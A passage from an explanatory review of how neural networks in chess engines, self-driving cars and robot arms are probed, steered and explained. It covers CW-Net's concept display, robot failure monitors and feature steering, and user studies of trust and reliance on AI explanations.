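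A bigger change is to play Chess960, which randomises the arrangement of the pieces on the back row. This makes memorised openings useless, but strategic ideas such as controlling the centre still apply. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that also plays without search. They report that its rating falls from 2750 in standard chess towards amateur level in Chess960.

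To find out why, they trained probes to recognise six concepts in standard positions and tested them on 240 positions from Chess960 games. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away) and from 85.7% to 74.6% for pawn play in the centre. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts.

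That may be right, but the probes are weak evidence for it. A probe trained on standard positions can fail on others because the probe does not generalise, even if the network still represents the concept. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions did not do much better, but they had just 40 examples of each concept. The fall in playing strength is more convincing, because it shows directly that the network does not generalise well. A designer would have learned this sooner by having the network play Chess960 than by studying its concepts in standard chess.

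### What a designer can do with a known mechanism

Pomerleau corrected ALVINN by changing its training images, whereas the researchers in the Sokoban and freight-car experiments changed the trained network itself. Editing a network can be faster than retraining it and can affect less of the system, but the edited direction or feature may have other functions. Disabling the graffiti feature and its counterparts barely reduced accuracy, but steering Leela made it fail one puzzle it had previously solved for every four it newly solved. Designers who edit a network therefore need to test it on ordinary cases as well as the ones they want to correct.

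Studying the mechanism can also help in choosing a remedy. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether Leela's training goal was at fault, as it was with the Video Pinball player. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search went to the right move. The goal was therefore sound, and the network probably made these mistakes because such positions almost never came up in training.

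This suggests two remedies simpler than steering. One is to let Leela search for longer, which recovers forgotten puzzles, although the final layer's bias increases the computation needed. Removing the final layer would reduce that computation but make the program worse at puzzles it already solves. The other remedy is to add more positions with sacrifices to the training games. That might help only with sacrifices similar to the added ones, since practice with some loops did not teach the Go program KataGo to handle others.

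## Tests on robots and self-driving cars

Mistakes by a self-driving car are more dangerous than Leela's missed checkmates, which only lose games. If the car fails to detect a cyclist, it can kill someone, possibly before the person behind the wheel has time to react.

Robots also act in sequences, which makes it harder to say what went wrong. If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time, and a task takes 50 steps with no chance to recover, it will complete the task only 61% of the time (0.99^50). The visible failure may come well after its cause, as when a robot drops a cup because it gripped the handle badly two seconds earlier. A self-driving car may have separate programs for detecting objects, proposing paths, choosing a path and braking in an emergency. Marcus pointed out that this makes the cause of a failure harder to find. It also allows one program to hide a fault in another.

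Companies are already trying out robots controlled by neural networks in factories. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as its most capable of this kind. DeepMind evaluated it on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying bows on gift boxes, and its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline's, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in containers in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96%. DeepMind did not disclose the number or length of the trials. One model tracked the workflow and another moved the arms and hands. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot sorting 50 would make about two mistakes, and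 an engineer would have to work out which model was responsible.

### Named concepts in a self-driving car

Most research on explaining self-driving cars has used simulations. Researchers from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, however, tested their concept-wrapper network (CW-Net) in a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) described it in the preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. A later version appeared in Nature on 2 September 2026, according to the MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026).

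Motional's planner uses data from cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The planner generates candidate paths, and a deep network in it chooses among them. CW-Net keeps most of this trained network but replaces its last layer. A classifier turns the network's activations into values for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the new last layer chooses a path using only these values. MIT News reports that the researchers trained the classifier on 130 million driving scenes with several labelled concepts each, and designed CW-Net to copy the original planner's decisions.

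A simplified example with made-up numbers and two concepts shows how the choice works. Suppose the last layer scores each path as

score = 2 × (makes progress) − 3 × (approaching stopped vehicle).

If the values for driving on are 1 and 0.8, driving on scores 2 − 2.4 = −0.4. If the values for braking are 0 and 0.1, braking scores −0.3, so the car brakes. If the "stopped vehicle" value for driving on had been 0.2, driving on would have scored 1.4 and the car would have continued.

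The driver's display therefore shows the same concept values that determined the path. This makes the explanation faithful, which a probe's output may not be. The explanation is also introspective in Sheh and Monteath's sense.

However, this guarantee covers only the last step. The layers that compute the concept values are as opaque as before, like those below the prototypes in Rudin's bird classifier. Each concept value does affect the path, but its name may not describe what it measures. For example, the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" may be high for reasons unrelated to stopped vehicles.

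The explanation describes the modified planner, so it is faithful to the car's behaviour only if that planner is driving. Kenny and colleagues report that the change altered driving scores by less than 1%, which suggests that designers need not give up much performance. But two planners with nearly the same average score can behave differently in rare situations, which matter most for safety.

### Three unexpected stops

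In the road tests, a safety driver sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a case in which the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding as if there were a stopped vehicle ahead. Tomov, who helped lead the research at Motional, attributes this to the planner's training data and says CW-Net's explanation helped the team predict the stops and eventually fix the problem.

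Removing the cone was enough to disprove the driver's theory. The display then showed a high value for a stopped vehicle, which gave the researchers something more specific to investigate than the stop itself. It could not show why the value was high, so they still had to look for the cause in the training data or the lower layers.

In another case, the car consistently stopped for a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. CW-Net's display suggested otherwise, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis confirmed that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency system had braked when the car got too close. MIT News says the planner's model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, though according to Tomov the car as a whole did detect the cyclist.

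This is the most valuable of the road cases, because the car's behaviour gave a false impression of safety. Suppose the emergency system fails in 1% of such encounters. If the planner also misses only 1% of cyclists, and the two failures are independent, the car will hit one cyclist in 10,000. If the planner misses every cyclist, the rate rises to one in 100. Yet a test of 30 encounters would have a 74% chance of passing without a collision (0.99^30). A record of which system applied the brakes would also have exposed the fault, without any explanation of the network, but somebody would have had to think of checking it after a stop that looked normal.

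In the remaining case, a stop near parked cars, Kenny and colleagues used a variant of CW-Net that ran in parallel with the planner, so the displayed concepts did not determine the path. This explanation was therefore less faithful than the other two. The concepts may have matched the factors that led the planner to stop, but the design did not guarantee it.

The researchers dropped a fourth case because the fault was in the part of the system that generates candidate paths. CW-Net explains the choice between paths, so it cannot explain why a better path was not among the candidates. An engineer who relied only on the display could spend a long time examining the wrong component.

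### What the low precision means

The preprint reports an accuracy of 54%, a recall of 77% and a precision of 23% for CW-Net's concept classifier. This means that the classifier detects a concept in 77% of the cases where it is present, and that 23% of its detections are correct.

If the three figures were for a single concept, that concept would be present about 16% of the time. A classifier that always output "absent" would then be correct 84% of the time, well above 54%, but it would be useless as an explanation. Precision was 20% for stopped vehicles, 10% for being close to something and zero for bicycles.

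Some of these errors may be informative. The car stopped near the cone because the value for a stopped vehicle was high, although no stopped vehicle was there. This false positive lowers the classifier's precision, but it correctly explains the stop. The display is meant to show what determined the car's path, and a faulty planner will sometimes respond to things that are not there. A driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road can reasonably prepare for the car to brake.

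A less favourable possibility is that the concept has the wrong name. If the value is high whenever there is any reason to slow down, the label "approaching stopped vehicle" will be correct only occasionally, and it will mislead an engineer who searches the training data for stopped vehicles. The road cases do not rule this out. One could test it by showing the car many kinds of obstacle and seeing which raise the value.

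The figure for bicycles also raises the concern that CW-Net itself might have caused the planner to miss the cyclist. If the original network responded to cyclists but the classifier did not pass this information on, the modified planner would lack information that the original had. The configuration fault reported by MIT News makes this less likely, because it suggests that the problem arose before the classifier ran. Comparing the original and modified planners on the same encounters would show whether CW-Net was the cause.

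The figures come from the preprint, and the version in Nature may report better results. MIT News says that the large training set enables CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in many settings, which is hard to reconcile with a precision of 23%.

### Mistaken beliefs about the car

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study that measured how strongly 120 people agreed with the safety driver's mistaken belief about the car's behaviour. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them, so the explanations helped people reject that belief.

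But the researchers had chosen situations in which the obvious explanation was wrong. In ordinary driving the obvious explanation is often right, and a display with many false detections might lead people to reject it. A study that mixed ordinary stops with puzzling ones would show whether the display helps more than it misleads. MIT News reports larger online studies, based on situations recorded in Las Vegas, in which CW-Net improved people's predictions of what the car would do. Prediction is a more useful measure for a safety driver, who has to decide before the car makes a mistake whether to take over.

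### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models control many recent robots, including those that use Gemini Robotics 2.5. Developers take a network already trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot movements when given a camera image and an instruction such as "put the black bowl on the plate". Like a vision transformer, the network computes activations in each layer for every patch of the image. It also computes them for every word of the instruction and each part of the coming movement.

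Designers have two common ways of getting movements out of such a network. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, uses rarely needed entries in its vocabulary as codes for movements, so it produces a movement the way a language model produces a sentence. The 3-billion-parameter π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a second network, called an action expert, which uses the activations of the image-and-language part to turn random numbers, in several steps, into a short series of movements. Developers usually train either kind further on demonstrations by the robot it will control.

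### Moved objects and moved cameras

After this further training, such models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. This success can be fragile. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a model that reliably put a can of soup in a basket but dropped it off the table when they moved the basket five centimetres to the left. They also cite tests from 2025 in which the models OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0% success on every LIBERO task when testers moved objects slightly. The newer π0.5 reached at most 38%.

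Ahmed, Nag and colleagues also note in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) that these policies fail sharply when the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting state changes. A likely reason is that the training data did not force the network to separate things that always occurred together. If the camera never moved during the demonstrations, a cup's position in the image was enough to determine where the arm should go. When the camera moves, the cup appears elsewhere in the image even though it is in the same place on the table. An unfamiliar starting position can set off the kind of growing error that Pomerleau tried to prevent by shifting and rotating ALVINN's training images.

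Written instructions can have surprisingly little effect on a robot's behaviour. With no instruction at all, π0.5 completed 31.6% of attempts on tasks where the scene made the goal fairly obvious, but only 5.8% where it did not. When Grant and colleagues told it not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Yet a probe could identify the type of instruction from the late layers with over 99% accuracy, in this model and others, so the information was present even though the robot's behaviour largely did not depend on it.

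### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the networks. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then substituted them for its activations during another task in a different scene. In simulation, π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 attempts. The effect was much weaker in two of the other four models, at 52.1% and 57.0%. These percentages leave out moments when the robot's movement resembled both tasks about equally.

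They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm, using a task in which it put a soft toy in a bowl and another in which it stacked two blocks. The table shows how often the arm followed the recorded task instead of the one in its instruction:

| Activations substituted | Told to move the toy, blocks recorded | Told to stack blocks, toy recorded |
|---|---|---|
| From the recorded task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
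| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, of equal size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

Grant and colleagues next moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. With the recorded activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 attempts and grasped either empty air or whatever block was there. They conclude that these models store movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why the models fail when objects move.

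The experiment shows convincingly that the substituted activations determine where the arm goes, but the conclusion goes further. The researchers replaced activations in two late layers of the action expert, where the network may already have computed the object's position from the image. Activations recorded with the toy in its old place would then encode that place, whether the model normally locates the toy or repeats a memorised path. Without any substitution, the real robot did reach for the moved object. The tests that only moved objects are therefore better evidence of the weakness, and the substitution experiment mainly shows where the network represents the target.

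### Reading and steering the features of a robot

In an earlier study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) tried to change how a robot moves without changing its task. In certain layers of the robot's network, each unit multiplies a fixed set of numbers by its own activation and adds the result to the network's activations. The researchers translated each set into the words it would make most likely if the network were producing text. After robot training, many units' sets still corresponded to words related to one another, although the network now produced only movements.

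The researchers then selected groups of units associated with words such as "slow" or "low" and held their activations at a fixed value. In simulation, activating "fast" units made OpenVLA's arm move 27.7% further on average than activating "slow" ones. They also tested a version of π0 on a real arm, with ten runs per condition. Activating "low" units produced the lowest paths as the robot lifted a toy penguin into a basket, and had more effect than adding "low" to the instruction. Activating "high" units made no clear difference.

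The result for speed was similar, with an effect for "slow" but not for "fast". However, the robot carried out only the normal movements. The researchers computed what the network would have done under each condition so that they could compare the conditions on identical images. This isolates the effect on a single decision but does not show whether a robot steered in this way would finish its task. The researchers also acknowledge that the same units might mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

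Later studies mostly use sparse autoencoders, and researchers disagree about whether these show that robot policies contain general concepts at all. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues found mostly memorised features, which were active in only a few attempts or scenes. At most one feature in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. Ahmed and colleagues think Swann's team found so few general features partly because it averaged the activations for all parts of the image, instruction and movement before training the autoencoder.

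Grant and colleagues' findings make this plausible. They replaced π0.5's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. Averaging over the parts of the movement reduced success in simulation from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction preserved more than 95% of the variation. The averaging removed the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. As with image classifiers, a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the features are useful.

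### Detecting and explaining failures

Ahmed and colleagues built their method, MIND, to avoid this problem and to explain failures as they happen. Suppose a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. An observer cannot tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or started closing too early. MIND looks for features that could distinguish these cases:

1. A sparse autoencoder separates the activations for each image patch, word and part of the movement into features.
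2. Each feature can receive a name from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A name counts only if it is correct at least 90% of the time the feature is active, including on new attempts.
3. During a task, a monitor records which named features are active, how active they have been recently and how often they switch on and off. A weighted sum of these numbers gives a failure score.
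4. If the score stays high for several frames, the monitor raises an alarm and lists the concepts that contributed most. A language model turns this list into a short note.

The contributions follow from

score − usual score = Σ weight × (current value − usual value).

For example, suppose "gripper closing next" has a weight of 2 and has been active in 80% of recent frames, compared with a usual 30%. It adds 1.0 to the score. If "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and has been active in none of those frames, compared with a usual 50%, it adds 1.5. The note would then report the missing grasp and the early closing. The calculation gives each feature's exact contribution to the alarm, but it doesn't show whether those features caused the robot to fail.

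The researchers tested this in simulation by forcing individual features to stay active. In OpenVLA, 12 of 14 movement-direction features had the expected effect, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, the features moved the arm along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. Keeping one feature active reduced movement in its named direction from 36% of steps to 6%. A feature whose name correctly predicts a robot's next movement can therefore still produce the wrong movement when an engineer uses it to control the robot.

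In simulation, MIND caught 99% of π0.5's failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor that used all the activations, without names, caught 95% and had twice as many false alarms. Making the monitor readable therefore did not make it less accurate. The researchers had moved and rotated objects so that the robot would fail in about 30% of attempts. These failures may have been easier to detect than those in normal use.

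Results on a real arm were weaker. In one task the arm had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and in the other it had to stack cups. The researchers could not rule out that the main monitors performed at chance. On the stove task, the best variant caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm. On the cup task, it caught every failure involving the second cup but none involving the first. The operator stopped failing attempts quickly, so the recordings contained little of the behaviour that the monitor needed to learn.

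Explaining the failures was harder than detecting them. The written notes identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA, about a third of cases for π0.5 in simulation, and 3 of 8 on the real stove task. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well in simulation. Yet the notes were mostly consistent with the record of active features, and the concept ranked most important changed little when the researchers refitted the monitor. An explanation can therefore give an engineer the wrong diagnosis even if it is stable and agrees with the network's features. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the wrong diagnoses to their list of concepts, which does not cover every stage of a task.

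### Correcting a robot without explaining the fault

In *SteerAct*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use internal features to prevent failures instead of describing them. For each task, they record 24 attempts and label each a success or a failure. They then look for the one sparse-autoencoder feature whose changes over time best separate the two groups. The method counts patterns in groups of three values, such as "low, high, middle", and ignores the feature's average level. During a new attempt, it adjusts the feature only if the pattern so far looks more like a failure than a success.

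The researchers tested this on a real robot with π0.5, in 90 attempts per method across three tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent. COAST is a rival method that steers many activations towards those of successful attempts:

| Task | No steering | COAST | SteerAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 33.3 | 26.7 | 53.3 |
| Moving a table-tennis ball | 40.0 | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| Pushing a cube | 20.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
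| Average | 31.1 | 21.1 | 52.2 |

The gain over no steering is unlikely to be due to chance. A method based on the work of Swann and colleagues averaged 40.0%, and SteerAct's lead over it could be due to chance. In simulation, SteerAct raised π0.5's average success from 69.0% to 77.7% on one set of tasks and from 62.3% to 71.9% on another. On a third set, steering at every step reduced success slightly, from 23.6% to 22.4%, while steering only when the method detected a likely failure raised it to 36.1%.

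SteerAct chooses the feature that best separates successes from failures, and nobody has to know what that feature represents. It can therefore correct a robot without making the robot more transparent. This may be enough for a designer who wants a robot to fold cloth more reliably, although the designer would have no particular reason to expect the correction to work after someone moved the camera. An investigator would learn little from it about why the robot had failed.

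### How much these tests can establish

Tests on real machines can reveal faults that tests of a single network would miss. Kenny and colleagues needed to test both the planner and the complete car to recognise the danger, because the planner headed for the cyclist but the car hid this by stopping. Testing the planner alone would not have shown that the car hid the problem, and if they had watched only the car, they might have considered it safe.

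The evidence from such tests is thin, however. CW-Net's road results cover only three situations with one company's planner. Tomov describes this planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", which made it a good source of faults to explain. A mature planner should fail less often and perhaps less obviously, so a driver might see hundreds of false detections for each useful warning. The preprint mentions tests only on a closed course or private lot, whereas Tomov adds public roads around Las Vegas, where a display would have far more to respond to.

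The robot arm results are based on small numbers too. MIND's 3 correct diagnoses out of 8 are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%. Nearly all of these experiments also took place on a tabletop, with a few objects and tasks that the researchers chose.

The people who built each method usually tested it themselves, so their results are not neutral. Motional's employees, for example, helped to write the paper on CW-Net. According to Grant and colleagues, COAST's developers found that it raised success rates in several models, but when Zhou and colleagues tried one version of it on their robot, success fell by ten percentage points. Zhou and colleagues had a competing method to promote, so their result is not neutral either. An outside group would need to compare the two methods on the same robot.

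Planted faults would be a stronger test of displays like CW-Net's. Engineers could disable the planner's response to cyclists in some cars and leave it intact in others, keeping emergency braking active in all of them. Safety drivers on a closed track could then try to tell whether their car had the fault, with and without the display.

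## Experiments on users' trust and interviews with developers

A safety driver watching a display like CW-Net's could say afterwards that she trusted the car, even if she had kept overriding it. She could also rely on the car completely and never touch the wheel. To be safe, she needs to leave the car alone when it is right and take over when it is about to make a mistake. Studies of explanations often measure one of these outcomes (stated trust, reliance, or appropriate reliance) and draw conclusions about another.

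### Stated trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Questionnaires measure how much people say they trust a model. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision viewed 60 heat maps and rated their agreement with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A high rating means that a heat map was convincing, whether or not the classification was right. *ReShap* (2026) has people rate their trust in two versions of an Atari player on a five-point scale and calls this a "trust calibration task". Calibration would also require checking whether the player with the higher rating made better decisions.

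Researchers began measuring users' trust before deep learning. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) write in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* that early researchers used explanations to persuade customers to accept recommendations from systems that the researchers themselves understood. The builders of a deep network often do not know why it works, so an explanation could increase users' trust in a faulty system. Davis and colleagues recommend measuring how well people do a task with and without the explanation.

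How much people say they rely on an AI system is only a rough guide to how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between the two, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425² ≈ 0.18).

Following advice is only good if the advice is. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that took this into account. About half used a pair of measures based on cases where the person and the system disagree at first:

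- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong and the system right. It is the share in which the person switches to the system's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right and the system wrong. It is the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

Suppose two people each label 100 photographs of birds, then see a network's labels and give their final answers. The network is right on 90 photographs and each person is right at first on 66. On 30 photographs only the network is right, on six only the person is, and on four neither is. One person copies every label from the network. The other switches on 27 of the 30 and keeps the right answer on three of the six:

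| | Copies every label | Judges each label |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0% | 50% |

They are equally accurate, but the person who copies the network corrects none of its mistakes. If the network's accuracy fell to 60% on photographs from another region, so would that person's.

These measures require people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. That is realistic for a doctor reading an X-ray but not for a driver. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI system.

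### Spotting wrong labels

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people notice when an image classifier is wrong. It compared four kinds of explanation in 19 studies with 50 online participants each. Grad-CAM produces a heat map. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the picture and can show that evidence as a heat map. ProtoPNet, the prototype network from Rudin's group, compares parts of a bird with parts of training pictures. ProtoTree arranges such prototypes in a decision tree.

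In the first task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and the explanation for the network's prediction, without the name of the species. They then judged whether the prediction was right. The table gives the percentage of predictions they believed:

| Explanation | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
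| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, and their judgement added little. After seeing a Grad-CAM heat map, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. If the network were right 80% of the time, about 81% of the predictions they believed would be right (0.8 × 72.4 = 57.9, against 0.2 × 67.2 = 13.4). With ProtoPNet, the figure would be about 85%.

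Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. The experiment does not quite show this, because it had no group without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the species names were hidden. People may tend to believe a computer's prediction with or without an explanation.

In the second task, participants were less able to succeed by trusting every explanation. They saw explanations for four possible labels of the same picture and chose the label they thought was correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the network's prediction was right, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 26.4% with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

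Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four labels the network had chosen. When the network was wrong, participants who saw Grad-CAM heat maps identified its choice 53.6% of the time. The heat maps therefore gave people some help in working out what the network had predicted, but almost no help in judging whether the prediction was wrong.

Another problem with the prototype networks was that their similarity scores differed from people's judgments. Participants' ratings of how similar two bird parts were had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores. A person who reads "this looks like that" may therefore imagine a resemblance that played no part in the network's decision.

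*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE did not show people how these networks really work. HIVE hid the activation values, sorted the prototypes by class, and relied on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which vary a lot between people. The objection is fair, but Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because people in pilot tests found the full ProtoTree's explanations overwhelming. The tree has 511 decision nodes, so even a faithful and complete explanation can be more than a user can take in.

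Participants liked having explanations even though these had barely helped them spot errors. They wanted a network to be 6.2% more accurate before they would give up explanations for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving. Because the explanations helped so little, this preference is weak evidence that they are worth losing that much accuracy.

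Some experiments with pictures have had better results. Davis and colleagues describe one by Yang and colleagues in which people identified trees from photographs of single leaves. People given only the network's advice did about as well as the network, which suggests that they mostly copied it. They did better than the network when they were also given explanations. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) found that the choice of examples affects how people judge wrong classifications. One group saw the training examples most similar to the case in question, and another saw examples chosen to be both similar and typical of their class. The second group gave wrong classifications a lower average rating for correctness (2.49 against 2.83), while both groups rated right ones about equally (4.33 and 4.35).

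A bad explanation can also do harm. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions from examples. One group saw the examples with explanations, another saw them without, and a control group saw them with maps of whatever stands out in the picture, which contain no information about the classifier. The control group was worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than the group with no explanations. This design measures the effect of an explanation better than HIVE's because it separates the effect of useful information from that of merely seeing a map.

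### Predicting a game player

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made heat maps of whole objects for a network that plays the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The network estimates the future reward of each move. The researchers painted over one object at a time and ran the network again:

influence of object = value of the move with the object − value without it.

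Suppose moving right is worth 10 with everything on the screen. If it is worth 7 without the cherry, the cherry has an influence of 3, and if it is worth 14 without a ghost, the ghost has an influence of −4. Each score measures the effect of changing the input, so it avoids some of the problems of scores derived from gradients, although the network may respond oddly to a screen with an object missing.

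Forty people took part. In the first task they watched a five-second clip and judged whether a set of maps came from it. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the task to 65.5% in the second. In the second task they watched a clip and predicted the player's next move. Half of them then saw three screenshots from the clip, and half saw the corresponding object maps. The groups did about equally well, at 56.5% with screenshots and 58.0% with maps.

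With 20 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly lie between about 6 points in favour of the screenshots and 9 in favour of the maps. The maps also replaced the screenshots, so people with maps could not see the walls or tell what each object was. The experiment therefore does not show how much a map would help someone who also had the screenshots.

In one situation the player could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. Of the participants with screenshots, 75% predicted that it would go for the cherry. Of those with maps, 60% correctly predicted that it would continue down. The maps helped because the network valued the objects differently from a person. In another situation the screenshots helped more. An average over many situations can hide such differences. Kenny and colleagues' online study of CW-Net has a similar limitation, because it used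 only situations where the obvious explanation was wrong.

A later experiment with the same game asked for a deeper kind of understanding. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four players with different goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of a player's behaviour and asked which goal it was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time:

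| Explanation | Goal identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Video of the player in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the player's rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of its next move | 28.7% |
| Heat map | 22.5% |

Only the videos beat guessing for every goal. The forecasts did well mainly for the player whose goal was to die, because it was the only one with negative rewards. With the heat maps, people's most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People may have seen a ghost highlighted and assumed that the player's goal was to eat it, when the goal was to avoid it.

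People often felt very sure of their wrong answers. For the descriptions of the next move, those who felt more confident were less accurate. People's ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand did not correlate with how well they did. This is good evidence against relying on ratings to choose between explanations.

The video, the most useful explanation in this experiment, showed what the player did but not how the network worked internally. Seeing the behavior may be enough to identify a player's goal, just as a reader could have learned from a log of button presses that the pinball player never used its flippers. A video would be less helpful for finding out why a player with a known goal makes a particular mistake.

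### Following a faulty robot

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, used a mock fire to test whether people stop relying on a robot after they have seen it fail. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. After the volunteer had closed the door to fill in a survey, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot, now lit up, pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the volunteer had used to enter.

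All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including 13 who had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. The true rate of following after such a failure is probably at least 79%, since a lower rate would produce 13 out of 13 less than 5% of the time.

The researchers then tried more obvious failures on a smaller number of people. In one version the robot broke down on the way to the room, and an experimenter told the volunteer so. In another it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Robinette told R&D World that, of the 42 participants across all versions, including the main experiment, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it, and three left through the marked exit. Excluding the main experiment, 11 of 16 participants followed it.

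An online experiment by the same group had a very different result. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of a virtual maze twice and choose each time whether to use a robot guide. When the robot had performed badly, the share who said they trusted it fell by 53%. The correlation between stated trust and the decision to use the robot was 0.745.

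Stated trust and reliance matched well on a screen, and past mistakes reduced both, but mistakes had no visible effect in a smoky building. Georgia Tech's researchers suggest that people under time pressure treated the robot as an authority. Alternatively, the volunteers may have assumed that a university would not let its robot lead them into danger. Wagner's 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will carry over to real emergencies. The mock fire was closer to a real emergency than the maze was, but it was still staged.

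A hidden researcher steered the robot in the building, so these experiments are about robots in general and not about neural networks. They also did not compare a robot that explained itself with one that gave no explanation. They do show that people may keep relying on a machine after clear evidence that it is unreliable, so an explanation that reveals a fault may not be enough to make them stop.

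People may also fail to recognise a fault. In pilot tests for the maze, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another robot kept driving into a wall, and people did not understand what had gone wrong. The researchers dropped both versions because people noticed the failure too late or not at all. A robot that reported "I have not found the exit" would probably have helped these people more than a detailed account of its route planning.

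### What to tell a driver, and when

A driver supervising an automated car shows reliance by not taking over. UW-Madison's *What were they thinking?* describes a 2026 driving-simulator study of people who chose to take control. They reported lower trust than other drivers and looked more at the control for switching off the automation. Their brain activity also differed, but the researchers could not use the brain and eye data to predict who would take over. A takeover is appropriate only if the car was about to make a mistake, so counting takeovers alone cannot show that a driver's trust is well calibrated.

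The content of a car's messages to its driver can matter more than the amount of information they give. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) tested spoken messages in a simulator. Participants drove poorly when messages only announced an action, such as "The car is braking". They drove better with messages that gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and preferred these. Giving both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings, so measuring only how drivers felt would not have identified the safest message.

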